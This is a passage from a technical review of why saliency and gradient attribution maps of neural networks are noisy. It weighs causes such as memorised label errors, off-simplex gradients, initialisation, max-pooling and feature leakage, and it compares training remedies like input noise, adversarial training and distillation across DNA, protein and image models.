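For example, suppose the sequence has an A at some position and the slopes for A, C, G and T are (0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6). Their mean is 0.6, so the corrected slopes are (0.3, −0.1, −0.2, 0), and the A's score in the map falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The correction does not change the predicted effects of mutations, because it subtracts the same number from all four slopes. Replacing A with C, for instance, has a predicted effect of −0.4 both before and after the correction.

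The angle $\alpha$ between the gradient and the simplex shows how large the off-simplex part is:

$$\sin\alpha = \frac{|G\cdot n|}{\|G\|} = \frac{1.2}{1.26} = 0.95,$$

or about 73° in the example. In the networks that Majdandzic and colleagues examined, the angle exceeded 60° at 5–15% of the positions in a map, 45° at 10–20% and 30° at 20–40%. A vector pointing in a random direction would exceed these angles 6%, 18% and 39% of the time, so large angles were roughly as common as chance would produce. Many of them occurred where the scores were low anyway, and correcting those positions made little visible difference.

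Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on synthetic sequences with planted motifs, training four network designs 50 times each from different random starting weights. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the correct answer for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Larger starting weights produced much more off-simplex gradient, which makes sense if training leaves part of the initial off-simplex slope in place.

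This noise doesn't depend on memorisation. It appeared even though the planted motifs largely determined the labels and the researchers kept the parameters that did best on validation data. In silico mutagenesis (ISM) and SQUID avoid it because they run the network only on valid sequences. SmoothGrad's noisy copies are not valid sequences. The network's arbitrary behaviour on these copies can also distort the slopes parallel to the simplex, and subtracting the mean doesn't correct this distortion.

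Seitz and colleagues include the same subtraction in their standardisation. If they applied it to their GABPA maps, off-simplex slopes can't explain why the plain gradient maps changed late in training.

### Random starting weights and batch order

Two networks with the same design and training data still differ if they start from different random weights or see the data in a different order. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much this affects attribution maps. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers, on Imagenette. The copies had similar validation accuracies, between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image the researchers calculated the average map $\mu$ over all copies and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and from these a signal-to-noise ratio,

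$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}.$$

Below 1, the differences between networks are larger than what their maps have in common. The results for ResNet18 were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 1.00 |
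| GradCAM, middle layer | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| GradCAM, last layer | 1.59 | 2.36 |

GradCAM produces a coarse heatmap from gradients at a layer inside the network. Pure noise would give a ratio of about 0.18, because noise doesn't cancel completely in an average over 30 networks. After allowing for this, a ratio of 0.59 corresponds to an expected cosine similarity of about 0.24 between the gradient maps of two networks, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

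Most of the variation called "initialisation noise" seems to come from sources other than initialisation. In a separate comparison, Woerl and colleagues gave every network the same starting weights, so the networks differed only in random choices during training, such as the order of the batches. The ratio rose from 0.694 to only 0.830. If the average map was equally strong in both cases, about 70% of the noise variance remained.

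They also checked whether details of their set-up were responsible. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent gave a ratio of 0.79, and replacing batch normalisation with another kind of normalisation changed the ratio only from 0.694 to 0.702. The design of the network mattered more. On small pictures of clothing, the ratio rose with the number of filters, fell with the number of layers, and dropped sharply when they added ReLU units or max-pooling. The simplest linear models had by far the most consistent maps. Their loss has a single minimum, so different training runs approach the same solution, whereas a deep network can reach many different ones. Deep networks would therefore differ between runs even without memorisation, although different runs could also memorise the same examples in different ways.

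Rapid local fluctuations probably don't explain most of the variation, because SmoothGrad did little to make the maps more similar. Woerl and colleagues think the networks partly rely on different features of the object, which may also be true of the seizure networks that Black and colleagues trained. If so, only part of the variation is attribution noise.

Averaging the maps of 30 networks raises the ratio about 5.5-fold, from 0.59 to about 3.2. But a high ratio doesn't rule out noise from wrong labels that all the networks have memorised.

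### Architecture

Deep ReLU networks can have erratic gradients because each layer can fold the function computed by the layers before it. Two ReLU units can form a tent,

$$t(x) = 2\max(0,x) - 4\max\left(0,\,x-\tfrac12\right),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Ten tents in a row, each taking the previous one's output as its input, produce 512 peaks with slopes of 1,024 and −1,024. Two inputs 0.001 apart can then have opposite slopes, and no training data is involved.

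In 2017, Balduzzi and colleagues used the term "shattered gradients" for gradients that change quickly between nearby inputs, and *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) names shattering as a cause of noisy saliency maps. The evidence from maps is mixed. Woerl and colleagues found that deeper networks had less consistent maps, but Mehrpanah and colleagues found that depth had little effect on how fine-grained the gradients were. The evidence is also indirect, because neither result shows how quickly the gradient changes between nearby inputs.

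The evidence on max-pooling is more direct. A max-pooling layer shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window, so the gradient flows back only to the pixel with that value. If the window contains 3, 5, 4 and 1 and the incoming gradient is 8, the four values receive gradients of 0, 8, 0 and 0. Average-pooling would give each of them 2. Across the whole image, max-pooling produces a checkerboard-like gradient pattern.

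In *Saliency strikes back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced the gradient backwards through ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, and measured the gradient's fine detail at each layer. The amount of detail jumped at every max-pooling step. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly changed how the gradient developed across layers. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so this cause of noise requires neither training nor memorisation.

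To test whether the fine detail was useful, they filtered it out and measured the maps' faithfulness. They revealed or deleted pixels in order of attribution score and recorded the network's confidence. Filtering raised the faithfulness score from 0.18 to 0.27 for the plain gradient and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. This test somewhat favours the filter, because they had tuned its strength on other images to maximise the same faithfulness score. On a second measure, which compares the attribution scores of random sets of pixels with the effect of removing them, filtering made almost no difference.

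ReLU units add sharpness of their own because their slope jumps from 0 to 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced them with a smooth version, softplus:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{\beta x}\right).$$

The softplus function gets closer to a ReLU as $\beta$ increases. With $\beta = 0.9$, its slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over about 4.9 units of $x$. On Imagenette, replacing ReLU with this softplus lowered the average spatial frequency of the gradient from 0.390 to 0.202, a larger drop than SmoothGrad produced on the ReLU network. On four image data sets, with ten random seeds each, the frequency generally rose with $\beta$.

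ReLU networks learn faster, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training once a network reached a set validation accuracy. This makes the comparison fairer, but networks with equal validation accuracy may still have memorised different amounts. Bombari and colleagues showed that the activation function also influences how steeply a model fits noisy labels. Part of the difference in map noise could therefore come from memorisation, even though a ReLU network's gradient has jumps before any training.

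### Irrelevant features that pass through the network

A network may respond to the background of a picture even if the background doesn't influence its decision. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that this response is the main cause of speckle. Background patterns activate ReLU units, and the gradient flows back through every active unit.

In one experiment, researchers marked the background in 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and switched off the matching activations inside the network, a few at a time in random order. On average, the correct class kept the highest score throughout, so most background activations were unnecessary for the decision.

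In another experiment, they covered the upper left corner of every training image with the same random 10 × 10 pixel patch and trained a new network. Its test accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 74.6% for a network trained on the original images. The patch was the same for every class, so it contained no information about the label, yet its pixels still had nonzero gradients.

Kim and colleagues leave open why the network doesn't learn to ignore the patch. One likely reason is that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter that detects edges in the picture also responds to edges in the patch. Since the patch never changes, it only adds a constant to each score, which the network can offset elsewhere. Training therefore does little to make the network insensitive to the patch, just as it does little to flatten the off-simplex slope, and neither effect requires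 a memorised label.

The scores on the patch, like the bright dot in the gazelle photograph, are attribution noise even though they are faithful to the network. It is less clear how much of the speckle in ordinary images has the same cause, because real backgrounds vary and are often informative (water, for example, makes a ship more likely).

Two older explanations for noisy maps are that the gradient jumps between linear pieces and that important features saturate. Kim and colleagues criticise other researchers for building methods on these hypotheses without testing them, but their own experiments don't test the hypotheses either. They reinterpret the fluctuating gradient as a side effect of irrelevant features. Saturation, which Smilkov and colleagues also discuss, shrinks the gradient for an important feature. This can make the noise more prominent by comparison, but it doesn't explain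 what causes it.

Kim and colleagues developed RectGrad to remove the irrelevant part. It passes the gradient back only through units with a large product of activation and gradient. They tested several methods by replacing the highest-scoring pixels in all images with a constant value and retraining the network. A better map should cause a larger drop in accuracy. Averaged over different amounts of removal, accuracy was 0.539 for RectGrad, 0.557 for the plain gradient and 0.556 for random removal, so the gradient's ranking was no better than chance in this test.

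### Feature leakage

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) proposes that when the object of interest appears in different places in different images, the gradient for one image also highlights places where the object appears in other images. The paper calls this feature leakage.

Shah and colleagues tested saliency maps on BlockMNIST, an artificial data set in which each image consists of two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines with no information about the class. Networks reached 99.99% test accuracy, and blanking out the uninformative block almost never changed a prediction. Still, the saliency maps highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top and trained new networks, the maps highlighted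 only the digit. The pattern was the same in both versions, so the digit's varying position must have caused the maps to highlight the pattern in the first version.

They also prove that leakage can occur without memorisation. In their simplified data, an input has $d$ blocks, all containing a little noise, and the signal appears in one of the first $d/2$, chosen at random. The sign of the signal determines the label. They show that some infinitely wide two-layer network achieves the largest possible margin with a gradient that is equally large in all of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero in the rest. With ten blocks, five get the same score, although only one of them contains the signal in each input. The theorem concerns training on the whole distribution instead of a finite sample, so the network has no particular examples to memorise. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units also spread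 its gradient evenly over the five blocks while classifying every test input correctly.

Whether leaked scores count as attribution noise depends on the question. They mislead about which block determined this prediction, but they correctly identify places where a signal would matter. For example, a background stretch of DNA that reads TGAGTAA is one letter away from the AP-1 site TGAGTCA. A large slope towards C at the sixth letter would indicate that a mutation there could create a binding site, which is useful to someone studying mutations.

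### A different training sample

Maps also depend on which examples happen to be in the training set. Choi and Farnia, in *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, split image data sets into 2, 4, 8 or 16 parts with no images in common, trained networks on different parts and compared their maps for the same test images. For residual networks, the rank correlation between maps was:

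| Data set | 2 parts | 4 parts | 8 parts | 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The networks' predictions agreed better than their maps did. But low agreement between maps is weak evidence that the sample matters, because Woerl and colleagues found large differences between networks trained on identical data. The decline from left to right is more informative. It suggests that maps become more consistent with more data, although networks trained on smaller parts are presumably also less accurate.

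Choi and Farnia offer a theoretical reason why maps may need more data than predictions. They bound the difference between a map's error on training inputs and its error on test inputs. Compared with a similar bound for classification, theirs has an extra factor,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\prod_{j=1}^{i}\gamma_j\|W_j\|_2,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\gamma_j\|W_j\|_2$ limits how much layer $j$ can stretch a difference between two inputs. For ten layers, the factor is 10 if no layer stretches at all and 2,046 if each can double a difference. But these are upper bounds, and a larger upper bound doesn't prove that the actual error is larger.

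Sensitivity to the training sample overlaps with overfitting but is broader. Suppose an ordinary regression is fitted to 1,000 examples, with ten features of variance 1 and label noise of variance 1. With ten weights it can't memorise 1,000 labels, but each weight is typically off by 0.03, and a new sample produces different errors. A new sample may also contain different rare examples, from which a network learns different real features.

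The smaller of the earlier minimum-norm regressions, with 100 examples and 10,000 irrelevant features, is the opposite extreme, because with noisy labels nearly all its sensitivity comes from memorised noise. Models fitted to two separate samples have gradients with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 if the labels are exact, but close to zero if the labels are noisy, because each model has memorised different errors.

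Choi and Farnia's networks could lie anywhere between these extremes. Repeating their comparison on training data with a known share of flipped labels would show how much memorised label errors contribute to the noise in the maps.

### Which interventions should affect which noise

Cleaning the labels is the most specific test of the benign-overfitting explanation, because it should not completely remove any other cause of noise. Early stopping is less specific, since it should also make a network less sensitive to its training sample. Changing the seed or the training sample alters false scores that come from several causes. A good experiment on DNA would therefore correct the gradients, average the maps over many seeds, and then compare the maps for clean and partly wrong labels.

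In the table, "reshuffled" means the false scores move elsewhere without necessarily becoming smaller. Experiments support the entries marked "tested", at least for the networks studied. The other entries are predictions based on the mechanism. The gradient correction applies only to one-hot inputs such as DNA.

| Cause of noise | Clean labels | Early stopping | New seed | New training sample | Gradient correction | Changed architecture |
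|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised wrong labels | Removed | Reduced | Partly reshuffled | Reshuffled | Partly removed | Amount changes |
| Off-simplex gradients | Remains (tested) | Remains (tested) | Reshuffled | Mostly remains | Removed (tested) | Amount changes (tested) |
| Starting weights and batch order | Remains | Remains | Reshuffled (tested) | Reshuffled | Partly removed | Amount changes (tested) |
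| Max-pooling | Remains | Remains (tested) | Remains | Remains | Remains | Reduced (tested) |
| ReLU units | Remains | Remains | Remains (tested) | Remains | Remains | Reduced (tested) |
| Irrelevant features | Remains | Remains | Reshuffled | Reshuffled | Mostly remains | Amount changes |
| Feature leakage | Remains (tested) | Remains | Remains | Remains | Mostly remains | Remains (tested) |
| Choice of training sample | Reduced | Reduced | Mostly remains | Reshuffled (tested) | Partly removed | Amount changes (tested) |

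## Training methods that give cleaner maps, and what they say about the cause

Researchers have also tried to get cleaner maps by changing how they train the network, and each method roughly tests the benign-overfitting explanation. If memorised mistakes cause the noise, methods that prevent memorisation should remove it. If the direct cause is a steep or rough function, methods that only smooth the function should clean the maps even when the network still memorises. These explanations are hard to separate because many methods both prevent memorisation and smooth the function, and researchers rarely recorded how much each network had memorised.

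### How training can flatten a function

A simple smoothing method adds fresh Gaussian noise to each training input and leaves the label unchanged. With squared error and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average loss on an example the network already fits well is approximately

$$(f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2,$$

so training now penalises steepness at every training input. Adversarial training has a similar effect. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, show that an attack that may move each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ adds about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the loss's absolute slopes. This penalty favours maps with few high scores.

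A spectral-norm penalty limits how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, which limits the slope of the network's output everywhere. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) reports that it allows a closer fit to the training data than weight decay, which penalises all large weights. The spectral-norm penalty is therefore the closest of these methods to pure smoothing.

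In a linear model, smoothing and preventing memorisation are the same thing. In the earlier regression with 100 examples and 10,000 irrelevant features, adding input noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ shrinks the false weights from about 0.1 to 0.01, while the informative weight falls only from 0.99 to 0.91. The model also stops memorising, leaving about 90% of each label error unfitted. Weight decay of the right strength gives exactly the same solution. Deep networks can be smooth and still memorise, so experiments on them could in principle separate the two effects.

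### Several hundred networks trained on synthetic DNA

Majdandzic and colleagues compared the 327 networks, out of 390, that met the accuracy threshold. These networks cover 26 combinations of training method and design. For each combination, the table gives the average signal-to-noise ratio of the saliency maps, which is the motif scores divided by the highest false scores. Batch normalisation (BN) rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. Mixup trains the network on weighted averages of two sequences and their labels.

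| Training method | ReLU | ReLU, BN | Exponential | Exponential, BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.78 | 1.48 | 1.72 | 2.45 |
| Input noise | 0.94 | 0.88 | 2.49 | 2.98 |
| Noise at a random layer | 0.83 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 2.79 |
| Mixup | 0.75 | 1.57 | 1.93 | 2.46 |
| Mixup at a random layer | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.51 | 2.06 |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 1.57 | 1.36 | 1.78 | 2.04 |
| Adversarial training | 0.47 | – | 1.15 | – |

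The activation function of the first layer made the most consistent difference, with exponential activation giving better maps than ReLU for every training method. One likely reason is that a ReLU passes the gradient back equally for weak and strong matches to a filter. An exponential unit has a slope of 1.6 for a match of 0.5 and 148 for a match of 5, so strong matches dominate the map. This would happen whether or not the network had memorised anything.

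Smoothing helped only in some designs. The spectral-norm penalty doubled the ratio for ReLU networks without batch normalisation but lowered it in both designs with batch normalisation, plausibly because batch normalisation cancels the scale of a layer's weights, so shrinking them no longer flattens the function. Input noise helped in three of the four designs. The result for the fourth is uncertain because only four standard networks of that design passed the accuracy threshold.

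Training with input noise might clean attribution maps without reducing memorisation. Noisy copies of a one-hot sequence lie off the simplex, so training on them penalises the off-simplex slopes that ordinary training leaves unconstrained. Removing those slopes could be enough to make the maps cleaner.

All 390 networks used dropout and a form of early stopping, which both guard against overfitting, but their maps still varied widely. The labels contained hardly any mistakes, so memorised mistakes cannot explain most of this variation.

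*Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* (Labelson, Tripathy and Koo, 2021) also used synthetic DNA with a known answer and found that better test performance did not imply better saliency maps. In its experiments, well-tuned conventional regularisation gave maps about as good as those from mixup at a random layer. Mixup at a random layer is a modest standard, since it lowered the ratio in all four designs in the table.

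### Choosing a network when no correct map exists

Majdandzic and colleagues propose two measures of consistency for choosing between networks trained on real genomes. Both assume that real motifs recur across many sequences, whereas false scores fall on different letters in each one.

The first measure counts six-letter words. For each sequence, it takes the stretches with scores in the top 10% and compares the frequency $p(w)$ of each word $w$ in them with its frequency $q(w)$ in the whole data set:

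$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

If a map highlights random stretches, the two frequencies are nearly equal and $D$ is close to zero. A word that makes up 1 in 4,096 words overall but 1% of the highlighted ones adds 0.037 to $D$.

The second measure uses the scores themselves. It applies the gradient correction, then averages each of the four scores at a position with the corresponding scores at neighbouring positions. The corrected scores at each position add up to zero, so the four averages there define a point in three-dimensional space, and the measure records that point's direction from the origin. Motifs produce tight clusters of directions. The measure compares the distribution of directions with a blurred version, and the difference is large if the clusters are tight.

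Majdandzic and colleagues found that both measures broadly follow map quality and that the second is more sensitive. The averages they report for the 26 combinations give a more complicated picture. The correlations with the signal-to-noise ratio are:

| Measure | All 26 | 13 with exponential activation | 13 with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-letter words | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Directions of scores | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

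Much of the second measure's success comes from distinguishing exponential networks from ReLU networks, which a researcher can do without any measure. Among ReLU networks, the simpler word count works much better. Computing both therefore seems sensible.

Majdandzic and colleagues also applied the measures to real data, using 26 existing networks that predict how open DNA is. The network with the best predictions (a correlation of 0.69 with the measurements) scored 0.26 on the second measure, while a simpler one with a correlation of 0.60 scored 0.53. The simpler network may not be the better guide to biology, because, as they point out, a network that has learned a few motifs well scores higher than one that has learned many. The measures also do not identify the cause of the noise, since any false scores that differ between sequences would lower consistency, whether or not they come from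 memorised mistakes.

### Protein models with no mistakes to memorise

Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues (2023) give the clearest comparison of dropout and weight decay with smoothing methods in *Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful*. They made artificial protein sequences of 40 amino acids. In one task, a sequence belonged to the positive class if it contained an unbroken run of at least six amino acids from a certain set. Every sequence also contained a distractor, a stretch of six in which amino acids from that set alternated with others. The distractor was the same in both classes, so it carried no information about the label.

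They trained networks to 100% test accuracy and checked that removing the distractor did not change the predictions. They then measured what share of the highest-scoring positions belonged to the decisive run. Random scores would achieve about 0.15 for a run of six. For each kind of regularisation they used the strongest of three settings that kept accuracy perfect. The results for convolutional networks on the three tasks were:

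| Training | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 0.41, 0.43, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.42, 0.47 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.83 |
| Dropout | 0.39, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.86, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.89, 0.81, 0.81 |
| Weight decay | 0.45, 0.52, 0.50 | 0.85, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.86, 0.88, 0.86 |
| Input noise (low) | 0.81, 0.82, 0.79 | 0.80, 0.77, 0.84 | 0.85, 0.84, 0.87 |
| Adversarial training | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 |

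Training with input noise nearly doubled the precision of the plain gradient, and adversarial training made it almost perfect. Dropout and weight decay did not meaningfully improve precision, apart from two unexplained high values for SmoothGrad.

A fixed rule determined every label, so the networks had no wrong labels to memorise. Memorising wrong labels therefore cannot explain the unregularised networks' poor gradient maps or the improvement from input noise. The failure of dropout and weight decay is also not evidence against the benign-overfitting explanation, because there were no memorised mistakes for them to prevent.

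Rapid fluctuation of the gradient is not a convincing cause either, since SmoothGrad barely improved the unregularised networks' maps. Saturation would fit the results better, because it can shrink the slopes on the decisive run until they are smaller than the tiny slopes elsewhere. Integrated gradients largely avoids this problem. Input noise and adversarial training directly penalise slopes on the distractor, and removing those slopes does not reduce accuracy.

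Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on 36,000 variants of a real antibody to predict whether each one binds its target. Aligning the sequences had inserted gap symbols that do not encode the label. The unregularised network's gradient gave these gaps substantial scores, while the gradients of the networks trained with input noise or adversarial attacks gave them little weight. Real binding data probably contain some errors, but the comparison does not show whether the networks had memorised those errors.

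### Why dropout and weight decay may not help

Even if overfitting causes the noise in other data sets, dropout does not reliably prevent overfitting. The GABPA network that Seitz and colleagues trained used dropout and still classified its training sequences almost perfectly. Dropout also trains a network not to depend on any particular unit, which may lead it to base its decision on more features.

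Steepness could still cause the noise even though weight decay failed to reduce it. The failure is surprising because smaller weights should mean smaller slopes, but the precision measure depends only on how the slopes rank. In a four-layer ReLU network without bias terms, halving every weight divides all the slopes by 16 and leaves their ranking unchanged. Weight decay would improve precision only by shrinking false slopes more than true ones, as it does in the regression example. There is little reason to expect this when the same filters respond to both the decisive run and the distractor.

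### Adversarial training and sharper maps

Adversarial training also gives cleaner gradients for images. On the artificial digits with a known data manifold, Bordt and colleagues found that it raised the average share of the gradient in the tangent space, which contains the directions of realistic change, from 0.31 to 0.68. In squared length, that share grew from about a tenth of the gradient to nearly half. It also rose on the other data sets they tested.

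It does not always work. In experiments by Majdandzic and colleagues, it lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by about a third with exponential activation and by 40% with ReLU. The word measure fell even more, from 0.55 to 0.10 and from 0.65 to 0.13, so the drop was probably not specific to the ratio. It is unclear why the method helped with proteins but did harm with DNA. Another comparison, *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, finds that adversarially trained networks have more stable maps on smaller data sets but lose this advantage on larger ones.

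Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured several properties of attribution maps separately. They trained each network normally, adversarially, and adversarially with an extra smoothing block. The block blurs the feature maps (the grids of activations inside the network) with a small Gaussian filter and adds the result to the originals. The table gives the results for plain gradient maps on a dataset of small clothing pictures, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, in that order.

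| Measure | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9, 90.9, 96.3 | 79.9, 80.5, 70.8 | 80.3, 80.8, 66.6 |
| Sparsity (higher = fewer high scores) | 0.54, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.74, 0.68, 0.53 | 0.73, 0.67, 0.54 |
| Output-side instability | 11.03, 2.33, 2.74 | 13.12, 2.55, 2.88 | 11.77, 2.54, 2.77 |
| Faithfulness | 0.22, 0.20, 0.13 | 0.21, 0.23, 0.13 | 0.23, 0.24, 0.19 |

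Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and they changed less when the researchers added noise to the image. But by the output-side measure the maps became less stable, and the smoothing block reversed only part of this. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that sharper maps can be less stable. Their measure is the largest value, over nearby images with the same predicted class, of

$$\frac{\left\|\left(\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\right)/\Phi(x)\right\|}{\|z(x)-z(x')\|},$$

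where $\Phi$ is the map, $z$ is the list of class scores, and the division in the numerator is pixel by pixel.

This formula could make a sparse map look unstable even if it is stable. A pixel whose score rises from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one whose score rises from 1 to 2, and a sparse map has many pixels near zero. Adversarial training also makes the class scores less sensitive to small input changes, which shrinks the denominator, so the ratio can rise even if the map changes less. For example, if the map changes by 20% and the scores by 0.1, the ratio is 2, but if the map changes by 12% and the scores by 0.04, the ratio is 3.

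The faithfulness row is more informative about errors in the maps. It measures how much removing the highest-scoring pixels harms the prediction. Adversarial training alone made little difference to faithfulness, even where the maps became much sparser.

People nevertheless preferred the cleaner maps. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students to rate, from 1 to 5, whether a map made them trust the classification. The average rose from 2.02 for normal training to 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. The networks the students trusted more were about ten percentage points less accurate on the study's two data sets.

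Memorisation may have contributed to these results. In the experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, adversarial training stopped a network from fitting about an eighth of the wrong labels. Bhusal and colleagues did not add wrong labels or report how closely each network fitted its training set, so we cannot tell from their comparison how much memorisation contributed.

In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) targeted roughness more directly by penalising the largest curvature of the loss at each training image. On CIFAR-10, this made it harder for attackers to change a map without changing the prediction, and accuracy did not fall significantly. This shows that smoothness makes maps more stable, though not necessarily correct.

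### Early stopping

Stopping training early should be one of the most informative tests, because a network usually learns the general pattern before it memorises wrong labels, but there is little direct evidence of how it affects maps. Bordt and colleagues' curve suggests that an early stop would preserve a better-aligned gradient, though their data had no label noise. Yoshida and Miyato found that during training the slope of the loss grew at test inputs and shrank at training inputs, while the gap between training and test performance widened. Either confident mistakes or a steeper score function could explain the growth at test inputs.

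### Ensembles and distillation

Averaging the maps of several networks removes false scores that differ between them, but every map requires running all the networks. Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*, avoid this through distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the predictions of others. They train ten networks on the same data from different starting weights, then train a single student network of the same design to predict the average of the ten predictions and how widely they vary.

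Zhou and colleagues, who give benign overfitting as one reason for the method, tested it on several kinds of gene-regulation measurements in flies and human cells. The students' maps were closer to the ensemble's average map than ordinary networks' maps were. Maps from students trained from different starting weights also agreed more with one another than those from ordinary networks did, and the agreement was still better when the researchers put all maps on the same scale.

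The first result follows partly from the training method, since the students learned to imitate the ensemble that supplied the reference map. Neither result shows that the maps reflect the biology more accurately. The students also predicted better than ordinary networks, especially with little training data, so their maps may have improved because they had learned the task better.

Distillation also seems unlikely to remove memorised measurement errors. Suppose a sequence has a true activity of 2.0 but a measured value of 2.6. If all ten networks have memorised the measurement, their average prediction is 2.6 and their spread is zero, so the student's target contains the same error. Distillation can remove the error only to the extent that the networks did not fit it. Its success is therefore better evidence that it reduces differences due to starting weights than that it removes shared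 label noise.

Distillation from a single network has no such averaging, and its results are mixed. In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) distilled a 152-layer residual network into a 34-layer one with five different settings. In every case, the share of fine-grained attribution that fell on the object was lower for the student than for the undistilled 34-layer network, and the smallest drop was about 8%. A transformer student improved, however, so the outcome depends on the student's architecture.

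### Which results could identify overfitting as the cause

The success of smoothing does not show that overfitting causes the noise, because input noise and adversarial training would also reduce off-simplex slopes, responses to irrelevant features and some effects of the starting weights. They improved maps on the artificial proteins and digits, which had no wrong labels to memorise, so something else made the gradients poor, at least in those cases.

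These results do not rule out that overfitting to wrong labels adds some noise. To measure this effect, one could extend the comparison suggested for the GABPA experiment, between clean and partly flipped labels on synthetic DNA, to networks trained in three ways: to a perfect fit without regularisation, to a perfect fit with a spectral-norm penalty, and with training stopped before they fit the flipped labels. If the flipped labels make the maps noisier only in the first case, memorising is harmless as long as the function stays smooth. If they do so in the first two cases but not the third, preventing memorisation matters more than smoothing. If they make no difference in any case, wrong labels are not the source of the noise in these networks.
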